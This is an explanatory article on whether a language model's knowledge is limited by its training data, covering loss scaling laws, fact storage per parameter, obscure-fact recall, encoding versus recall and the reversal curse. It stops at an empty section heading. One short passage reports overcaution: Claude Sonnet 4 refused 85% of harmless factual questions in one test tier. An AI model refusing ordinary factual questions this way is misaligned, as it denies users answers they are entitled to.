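# Whether a language model's knowledge is limited by its training data, and whether that limit is fundamental

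## What would it mean for data to limit a model's knowledge?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, including web pages, books, news, scientific papers and computer code. Since people wrote nearly all of that material, many conclude that a model can be no better than the text it learned from. IBM says that "AI is only as good as its data". The OpenAI researcher jbetker (2023), who had trained many models, went further in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, arguing that the dataset determines a model's behaviour and "nothing else" does.

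The slogan can mean several things, some of which may be true while others are false. It can mean that a model cannot state a fact its text never mentioned, or that it will repeat the errors in the text. It can also be a claim about ability, such as that a model trained on the games of mediocre chess players can play no better than they do. jbetker's version adds that architecture makes no lasting difference. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the rest. For example, a model may be unable to produce a stranger's phone number and still correctly multiply two numbers that no document ever multiplied.

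### How a language model learns

A model is a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple calculations. Adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them, control how strongly each part of the network affects the next. These parameters start with arbitrary values, so the network's first predictions are worthless. The training program takes a stretch of text, cuts it into tokens (words or parts of words), and has the network assign a probability to every possible next token. It then compares those probabilities with the actual next token and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody enters facts or rules of grammar. When a trained model completes "The capital of France is" correctly, it can do so because many small adjustments made sentences of that kind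 easier to predict.

Developers call this stage pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. Developers also train many models to write intermediate text, here called thinking, before the final answer.

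Post-training makes the claim that data limits a model's knowledge ambiguous, because "data" may mean only the pretraining text or may also include every rating and every result from an automatic checker. The broader definition makes the claim much harder to refute, but the claim then rules out much less, because a checker can supply information that no author wrote down.

### What makes training text good or bad

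"Quality" is just as loosely defined. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists dimensions including topical diversity, grammatical complexity, formatting debris, information density, factuality, fairness and safety, and notes that the definition usually depends on the intended use. The properties that matter most for knowledge are accuracy, legibility, coverage, frequency and form.

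The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names a technique that does not exist, illustrates failures of both accuracy and legibility. It appeared in the English text of two Iranian scientific papers in 2017 and 2019. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, attribute this to a probable mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. This is a failure of accuracy, because the text is readable but wrong. The phrase also has an older source in a failure of legibility. When two correct papers from the 1950s were digitised, the software garbled them by joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Given snippets of the original papers, OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently continued them with the nonsense term, while the earlier GPT-2 did not. The much later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still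 reproduced it.

Training data can limit a model's knowledge through coverage, which is whether a fact appears in the text at all. Pretraining text contains no reports of events that happened after it was collected, so developers connect models to databases of recent facts. Data can also limit knowledge through frequency, which is how often the material appears. Models tend to do worse in languages other than English, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links this to the smaller share of those languages in training sets.

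Form, meaning how the text states a fact, is the least obvious of the five. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models on the biographies, then trained them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, always in the same sentence order, the models could recite the text, but their accuracy on the questions could be as low as zero. Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies in different wordings or with the sentences shuffled. In the first case, the facts were present, true and legible, and the models had seen them often enough to memorise them, but the text did not vary enough in how it stated them.

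### Knowing a fact and working out an answer

All five properties apply most directly to facts, such as the height of Mount Everest, which a model must have learned from some source. A model can reach other answers by reasoning. For example, it can work out (7 − 4) × 7 in steps even if that exact calculation appears nowhere in its training text.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference in the training data. They asked two models, of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions each. For every question, they estimated how the probability of the model's answer would change if each of 5 million pretraining documents had been missing from training. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller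 model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The most influential documents for reasoning questions tended to demonstrate a method, such as a formula or code for the slope of a line, and the same documents influenced the answers to many questions of the same type.

The percentages are rough, because the reasoning questions were easy mathematics that the models already handled well and the 5 million documents were a small sample of the pretraining text, but the contrast is still informative. Reasoning also depends on data, but on data that teaches a procedure, so a model may be able to work out an answer that its training text does not contain.

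### The loss formula

Arguments about data limits often rely on a 2022 formula concerning loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts. To calculate loss, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text, then average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. The loss is zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and 0.69 nats if it gave each a probability of one half. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

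Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a scaling law to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published values of the constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

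An ideal predictor, which assigns every continuation its true probability, would still have a loss of E, the irreducible loss, because the next word of a text is rarely certain. The best possible transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with only N parameters has a loss that is higher by A/N^a. A transformer trained in practice, for a limited number of steps on D tokens, has a loss that is higher again by B/D^b. Both differences shrink with diminishing returns, and ten times as much text cuts the data term roughly in half. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 0.08 nats for limited size and 0.16 for limited data, on top of the irreducible loss of 1.69.

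Now let D be 300 trillion tokens, roughly one estimate of all the public human text usable for training. Raising 3 × 10^14 to the power 0.28 gives roughly 11,300, and 410.7 divided by 11,300 is 0.036 nats. A model trained on that much text would give the correct next token a probability only about 4% lower, on a geometric average, than the same model trained on unlimited text of the same kind.

The exact figure is not very reliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the constants fitted them poorly. The original team had rounded its exponents, and its fitting program had stopped too early. The data term at 300 trillion tokens is 0.031 nats with the unrounded constants and 0.011 with the re-fitted ones (E = 1.82, B = 2085, b = 0.366). All of these numbers are extrapolations to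 600 times the longest training run in the experiment. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four sets of scaling data, one of them from Besiroglu and colleagues, and searched for alternative constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. Far beyond the observed range, the fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the 2022 formula predicts larger runs poorly, and that its predictions get worse as the jump in size grows.

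Even if the value of 0.036 is correct, a model could still be missing a lot of knowledge. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens carry no rare fact. Suppose that one token in a thousand completes an obscure fact, and that a model gives each of those tokens a probability of only 1 in 1,000. Missing all of those facts adds just 0.007 nats to the average. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) partly avoids this problem by measuring knowledge questions and code separately and testing whether each gains more from extra data or from extra parameters.

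### What the irreducible loss measures

E measures how unpredictable the text is, not how true it is, so it isn't a ceiling on what a model can know. For example, a text could consist entirely of sums such as 7 + 4 = 11, with both digits drawn at random from 0 to 9. Nobody can predict the digits, so even an ideal predictor has an irreducible loss of 4.6 nats per line (the logarithm of 100). It still gets every answer right, because the answer follows from the digits. If every answer in the text were too high by one, the irreducible loss would still be 4.6 nats, but the ideal predictor would get every answer wrong. The blogger dynomight makes the same point about quality in *First principles on AI scaling*, noting that a model that predicts garbage well has a low loss.

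A language model's loss is exactly the entropy of the next token given its context, plus a measure of the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true ones (*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, 2026). More parameters and more data reduce only the mismatch. The entropy is a property of the text, but it also depends on how much context the predictor has, so there is no single "entropy of natural text". *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds its theory on how this entropy falls as the context grows. For contexts of 512 bytes, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from public models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best of those models, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638.

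The fitted constant E also reflects more than the entropy of the text. On computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) obtains a substantial irreducible loss from the 2022 formula and one close to zero from a rival formula, so the estimated floor depends partly on which formula researchers choose. Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on 23 differently filtered or rewritten datasets and found that the choice of training set shifted every constant, including E, even on the same test text. The entropy of a test text doesn't depend on a model's training data, so some of the fitted E must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the mismatch between training and test text or from error in the fit.

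### Three senses of "limited"

When a model cannot answer a question, the cause may be its dataset, in which case different training data would fix the failure. An experimenter can show this by changing only the text, keeping the architecture and training procedure fixed, and seeing the failure disappear. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with reworded biographies is a clear example.

A limit of the method is a gap that no data can close for a given architecture or way of training. The evidence for one is a failure that survives every change of text but goes away when the design changes. Allen-Zhu and Li also give an example of this. They trained models of the BERT type, an older design that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. These models mostly failed to answer the questions however varied the biographies were, except when the answer was a single word or a set of independent words,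 such as the parts of a birth date. That result counts against the strongest reading of jbetker's "nothing else". But no experiment can try all possible data, so repeated failure makes a limit of the method likely, and only a proof about the architecture makes it certain.

Whether a gap in a model's knowledge is due to its data can depend on how the model is trained. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions and answers into pretraining instead of saving them for afterwards, the model reached 86.6% accuracy on people whose questions it had never seen, even though they had not reworded any biographies. Having only one wording per person was therefore a serious handicap when the questions came after pretraining, but a mild one when they were mixed in.

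A limit in principle holds for any computable system, whatever its data and design. Establishing one requires a proof, such as those some researchers offer that hallucination is inevitable, and an argument that the task in the proof is the one people care about. Experiments can't establish such a limit, because the next design might succeed where the others failed, but a working system that performs the task would refute the claim. The true entropy of a source of text is a limit of this kind, because no predictor can average a lower loss on fresh text from the same source with the same context. In the toy example, no machine can average a loss below 4.6 nats, but that doesn't prevent a machine from getting every sum right, as a pocket calculator does.

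## How many facts can a model store, and which does it miss?

### Why a fact takes up room

A model can work out a sum that was not in its training data, but there is no way to calculate the year a particular university opened. If that year is not stored in the model's parameters, the model can only guess.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) contains a short proof that such facts need a minimum amount of space. Suppose a model has W parameters, each of which takes up b bits of computer memory. The parameters then have at most 2^(bW) different settings, so there are at most that many ways for the model to answer a fixed list of questions. Now suppose that the list has K questions with V possible answers each, and that one answer gives no clue to another. There are V^K possible sets of answers, and a design that can store any of them needs a different setting for each. Taking logarithms gives

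bW ≥ K × log2(V)

Storing each fact therefore takes log2(V) bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) calculates that a founding year takes about 9 bits if it could be any of roughly 500 years. Background knowledge can reduce this number, since fewer years are possible if the model can identify a university as modern. A fact takes no extra bits only when it follows from something else the model has stored. For a model of a given size, the inequality is a limit of the method that better training text cannot overcome. Only more parameters, or more bits per parameter, can raise that limit.

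### Bits per parameter

The inequality limits a model to b bits per parameter, but a trained model might store far less. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the shortfall in 2024 with a much larger set of invented biographies, covering up to 10 million people. They picked each person's details at random from fixed lists. From the lengths of those lists, they calculated that each person's details, excluding the name, contained 47.6 bits.

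They then trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters and calculated how much of this information each model had stored. A model that gives the correct university a probability of 1 has stored it completely, while one that gives it a probability of one quarter is 2 bits short. They did not count predictions of stock phrases such as "was born on", which carry no information about the person.

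When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3, whatever their depth or width. With 100 appearances, the figure dropped to about 1. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, so the models were using about a quarter of the space in an 8-bit parameter. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. These models had seen the facts in varied wordings and could also answer questions about the people the facts described.

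In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries exactly 11 bits and is independent of the others, so a model can predict the sequences only by memorising them. As the dataset grew, the total amount a model memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters doubled the memory each parameter takes up but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

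Much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter seems to come from what the researchers counted. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied two measures to the same models, one that scores six attributes of each invented person and one in the style of Morris and colleagues. At 16-bit precision the second measure was 1.5 to 2.1 times as high, because it also counts information about a person outside the six attributes. The task matters too, since models that had to memorise random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reached only about 0.8 bits per parameter. All of these figures come from particular training runs, so a better training procedure might store more.

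### What an 8-billion-parameter model can hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. That is enough for about 1.8 billion founding years at 9 bits each. The higher estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter gives 3.2 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a 7-billion-parameter model can store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together.

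Real models of this size store far fewer facts. A year is useless unless the model can link it to the right university, so the model must store names too. In the biography experiments, names took another 4 to 14 bits per person, depending on how many people there were. Parameters must also hold vocabulary, grammar and methods of reasoning. The figure of 2 bits also requires each fact to appear about 1,000 times, and most facts on the web appear much less often.

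Useful facts also share the model's limited capacity with everything else it memorises from the text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is only about 0.002 bits per training token. In the 2022 loss formula, the unpredictable part of an average token is 1.69 nats, or 2.4 bits, so the model could memorise less than a thousandth of the unpredictable content in its training text.

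When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real web text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. Given more text, they retained less about each passage and became better at predicting text they had never seen. One explanation the team offers is that a model without room for separate passages has to store what they have in common. Storing shared patterns helps with grammar and methods, but it helps less with facts such as founding years, which have little in common with each other. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) accordingly predicts that adding independent facts without increasing memory size lowers the accuracy of each one.

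### How junk text crowds out useful facts

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how much of this capacity remains for useful facts when most of the training text is junk. One eighth of the tokens came from the biographies they wanted the model to learn. The other seven eighths described 100 million other people. This text was just as legible and accurate, and it counted as junk only because its details came up so rarely that the model could learn almost none of them.

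With 100 appearances of each useful fact, the model stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. Longer training narrowed the gap to that junk-free result to a factor of 3 after 300 appearances and 1.3 after 1,000. The loss disappeared when the junk repeated text about the same 1,000 people, so the amount of irrelevant text alone did not cause it. A model soon learns such repetitive text and then gains little more from it.

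Putting the same special token in front of every useful biography also helped, much as a developer could put "wikipedia.org" in front of every paragraph from Wikipedia. Although the researchers didn't tell the model what the token meant, the loss at 100 appearances shrank from 20-fold to 2-fold, and at 300 appearances the model matched the junk-free result for 100. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can detect which sources are rich in learnable facts without being told, provided that the text identifies the source.

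The architecture and the number of parameters stayed the same, so this loss comes from the dataset. The size of the loss on real web data is uncertain because web pages mix repetition with one-off details in unknown proportions. Later experiments summarised in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) also suggest that the dataset matters, since changing the mixture of random facts and more structured text can abruptly shift what a model stores, and pruning the training data can help it use limited capacity better.

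### Obscure facts and model size

In the biography experiments, every useful fact appeared equally often, but on the web some facts appear in millions of documents and a great many, called long-tail facts, appear in only a few. Li tested how obscure a fact real models can recall, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Questions in the harder tiers include when a little-known museum opened, or what a computer scientist with few citations works on, with a paper or co-author as evidence. Li left out questions that a model could answer by calculation. The tiers were set using six reference models of increasing strength, so a question in the fourth tier is one that the fourth model answered and the third did not. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer.

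Li then scored 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The average score over the seven tiers rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variance in scores. Some were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number used per token, as one would expect if facts are spread over all the parameters.

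The way questions were selected may have made this fit look stronger than it is. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model answered them correctly and a larger one did not, which favours questions on which size helps. However, SimpleQA, a factual test that other researchers built, gives an R² of 0.90 on the ten models with published scores.

On many benchmarks, newer models do as well as older ones several times their size. According to an empirical rule known as the Densing Law, performance per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that applied to obscure facts, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li estimated a rise of 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The confidence interval extends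 to 0.33 points a month, or 4 points a year, so a slow improvement could have escaped detection. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that requires much more reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. Better training methods have evidently improved how well models of a given size reason, but have hardly increased the number of obscure facts they store.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the study's first version had raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to its own description, and that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5, whose real size is secret, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and questions in about four days, and has since revised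 the scoring and removed faulty questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion, so the method is still a poor way to estimate a closed model's size. The finding of no gain over time held in every test that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, including comparisons between models from the same developer and from the same family.

A cautious model can also appear to know less than it does, because the scoring treats a refusal like a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% and scored far higher overall.

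### Why being famous is not enough

Li also found that the models recognised highly cited researchers more often, but still frequently missed them. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations was recognised more than 15% of the time, and those with over 10,000 averaged 59%. Some people with few citations did well because they had created widely used software, which tutorials and course notes mention by name.

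The same pattern holds within a single subject. For prominent places and institutions, models gave the correct name in 73% of cases but the correct founding year in only 47%. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of documents may mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would suggest, and much worse on those of towns, perhaps because a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. Li concludes that each fact needs enough mentions of its own, but could not count those mentions directly without access to the training text.

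### Size and frequency together

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated service called SourceVerify checked the roughly 8,900 references that came back against scholarly databases. Each reference received a score between 0 and 1 for being real, correct in its details and relevant to the topic. The main analysis used 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and gave

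quality = σ(1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. With these constants, a model needs to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many scholarly works. Size alone explains 42% of the variance, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%.

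The smallest models were on the flat part of the curve near zero and mostly filled in a template. Only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B were verifiable, and eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Further up the curve, models often named a real paper but got the journal or the date wrong. Larger models also recalled less famous work. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

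The team explains the curve by treating recall as picking out a signal from noise. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, so retrieving one concept also brings up traces of others as noise. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the noise. Frequent mention in the training text strengthens the signal. The model recalls a concept when its signal is stronger than the noise, so small models miss rare concepts first. Taking the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio turns it into a sum, which is why the formula has two logarithms.

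The data are consistent with this account but do not establish it. It assumes that signal strength, usable dimensions and concept frequency all follow power laws, which the researchers could not check separately, and they chose the sigmoid for convenience. The evidence is correlational, since nobody varied how often a topic appeared while keeping the model fixed, and it covers only one kind of fact, in English. The catalogue count is only a proxy for a topic's frequency in the training text, and a topic with more papers also offers more different papers to recall. Models of equal size still differed by up to 0.23 in quality, so something other than size and topic must also affect quality.

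One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify and so has a financial interest in it. The other four compared the service with human judgements and found that it never classified a fabricated reference as real.

The formula also suggests that models would have to be much larger to do well on the rarest topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations to at least 80 times the size of the largest model in the fit, so only their order of magnitude is informative.

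### Changing only the size

Larger commercial models may also have had better training text, so comparing them with smaller ones can't isolate the effect of size. *Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes five Romanian models that avoid this problem. They have between 160 million and 6 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same 131 billion tokens in the same order. Rotaru tested them on 1,000 questions from the Romanian edition of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*. Each model's answer was the one of the four options to which it assigned the highest probability.

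| Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 160 million | 35.9% |
| 560 million | 42.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 51.6% |
| 3.2 billion | 61.4% |
| 6 billion | 65.0% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, though the gain ranged from 26 points for history to 13 for science and technology. But on a test of basic grammar, the models with 3.2 billion and 6 billion parameters scored almost the same. More text did not make up for a lack of parameters. The smallest model was trained on 791 tokens per parameter, compared with 22 for the largest, and its accuracy barely improved after an early rise.

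Since the models trained on identical text, gaps in its coverage cannot explain why the small ones did worse. However, Rotaru trained only one model of each size, and larger models may also be better at ruling out implausible options, so some of the gain may have come from something other than extra stored facts. Together with the capacity experiments, the result still suggests that size limits how many facts a model can store, while the frequency and form in which facts appear in the text influence which ones it stores. A developer could probably teach a small model any particular obscure fact by repeating it often enough, but could not teach it all such facts at once.

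### Looking facts up

The limit on storage applies to a model's parameters. Developers can get around this limit with retrieval, which means connecting the model to a search engine or database and adding the passages that the search finds to the user's question. The facts are then stored in the documents, and the model only has to find the right passage and understand it. A single document may be enough for a fact that would otherwise have needed hundreds of mentions in the training text.

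Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for topics too rare for a model to recall, and Li cites earlier work in which retrieval succeeded on unpopular facts that models couldn't recall on their own. But retrieval would invalidate Li's method of estimating a model's size, because a small model with a good search engine could answer questions from the hardest tier. No model scored above about 28% on that tier, which Li takes as a sign that none was looking up the answers.

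Retrieval only helps if the model searches the database instead of guessing. In Li's tests without retrieval, 37% to 47% of answers about founding years were wrong, compared with under 1% of answers about capitals, because almost any four-digit number looks plausible as a year.

The documents can also be wrong. Li checked a small sample of entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, against other web sources. About 95% of the founding years matched, but only 25% of the headquarters locations did, and many of the rest were out of date. For example, Wikidata still placed the electronics company Roku in Los Gatos, California, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019.

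## When a model gets a fact wrong, is the fact missing or out of reach?

A model may get a fact wrong even though the fact is stored in its parameters. Suppose a model fails to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. It may never have stored the fact, or it may be able to say where Oasis first played but be unable to get from the club to the band. A larger model or more training text could supply a missing fact, but might not help a model recall one it has already stored.

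### Testing one fact in ten ways

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't recall (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*). It has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick the facts and dropped any that were easy to guess, could change over time or had more than one correct answer.

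Two of the ten questions test encoding, which is whether the model has stored the fact. For the Oasis example, one would give the model the Wikipedia text that comes just before the club's name and have the model continue it. The other would give the same passage but end with a question, because models trained to chat don't always continue a text as expected. Both resemble the conditions in which the model probably learned the fact. The model must answer without thinking, so that it is less likely to work out a fact it never stored.

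Four more questions test recall, with no passage to help. Two are direct questions in different wordings, such as "Where did Oasis play their first show?". The other two are reversed: they give the club and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answers every question eight times and passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests, and counts as knowing the fact if it passes all four recall questions. Combining these results with and without thinking gives five profiles. The 13 models gave over 4 million answers in total. The table shows how the facts divided among the profiles for four of the models.

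| Profile | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 85.2% | 23.1% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with thinking | 13.0% | 31.6% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, but known only with thinking | 0.5% | 8.6% | 21.5% | 14.9% |
| Direct recall: encoded, and known without thinking | 0.9% | 36.2% | 61.6% | 72.2% |
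| Inference without encoding: not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The strongest models in the study encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of such facts, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

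The size of this gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions, two direct and two reverse. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but it passed all four for only about 65%. If only the direct questions counted, the share of encoded facts out of its reach would fall from 35% to 17%.

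Larger models seem to be better at both encoding facts and recalling them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that size improves encoding more than recall, because recall failures in the Gemma 3 family rose from 13% to 32% of all facts as the models grew. But the larger models had encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall. The study's figures imply that direct recall rose from 6% of encoded facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 47% in the 27-billion-parameter one.

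Rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63.3% of those from the unpopular ones. Changing a question's wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, perhaps because most Wikipedia facts already appear on the web in many different wordings.

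### Why rewording makes a fact usable

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on biographies of invented people, with one biography per person and the six details always in the same order. The model could recite the biographies but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Using a larger model and making more than a thousand training passes through the biographies did not solve the problem.

To find out why, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict each detail in a biography from the activity in the network's final layer at different points in the text. Just after the person's name, the classifier identified the employer only about 1% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy stayed close to that level until the word immediately before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100%.

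The model had apparently learned something like "the person with this birthday who went to this university works at Meta" rather than that Anya Briar Forger works at Meta. A question that gives only her name leaves out details the model needs to answer. The birth date, which came straight after the name, was a partial exception, with 33% accuracy.

With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, the model could no longer rely on one detail to predict the next, though the name still came first. The classifier could then identify all six details almost perfectly just after the name, and accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%. Accuracy was 41% with five wordings in a fixed order and 70% after shuffling the same six sentences five times, so changing the order seems to have mattered more than changing the words.

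A developer may not have to reword everything, because when only some of the people had varied biographies, the model also became much better at answering questions about the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small model to reword rare but important documents before pretraining, since it can reword a document without having been trained on its facts. They warn that waiting until post-training is often too late.

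### The reversal curse

Shuffling the sentences still leaves the person's name at the start of every biography. A question that gives the details and asks for the name therefore reverses the order of the text. In a companion study, Allen-Zhu and Li found that accuracy on such questions stayed near zero regardless of the model's size or training method, unless the training text also gave the details before the name.

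Berglund, Tong and colleagues independently found the same failure and named it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For some facts, every wording put the name before the description, and for others, every wording put the description first.

When a question followed the order of the training text, the models gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50% of the time. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was close to zero, and the models assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Training on other facts stated in both orders didn't help. The models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failures weren't due to a lack of logical ability.

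The team saw a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. This evidence is less direct, because the team didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text and other prompts might have produced better results.

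Next-token prediction may explain why a model trained on "A is B" can fail to produce A when given B. Each adjustment during training makes B more probable after text containing A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that this does not directly reinforce predicting A after text containing B. Models trained differently can do better. On one reversed task, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama, which predicts the next token.

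Changing the training text can also work. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-token prediction but added a reversed copy of every training text. The most successful versions reversed the word order but kept names intact, so a sentence that began with Cruise and ended with Mary Lee Pfeiffer had a copy that began with her name and ended with his.

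On the invented biographies, this raised the model's accuracy from 0% to about 99% when it was given all six details and asked to name the person, but accuracy stayed near zero when it was given only the birth date. The name came after all the other details in the reversed text, so the model had associated it with all of them together, much as it had associated the employer with everything before it in the original experiment. The gain for real celebrities was modest. A 1.4-billion-parameter model pretrained with reversed text named the child of a given parent 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained with the same amount of computation on ordinary text.

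*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) also reports overcoming the problem in next-token models by changing only the training data. The reversal curse is therefore largely a limit of the dataset for a developer who keeps next-token prediction. It is most likely to affect rare facts because, as Golovneva and colleagues point out, common facts tend to appear on the web in both directions, but a rare one may appear only once.

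### Does the model store the reverse fact?

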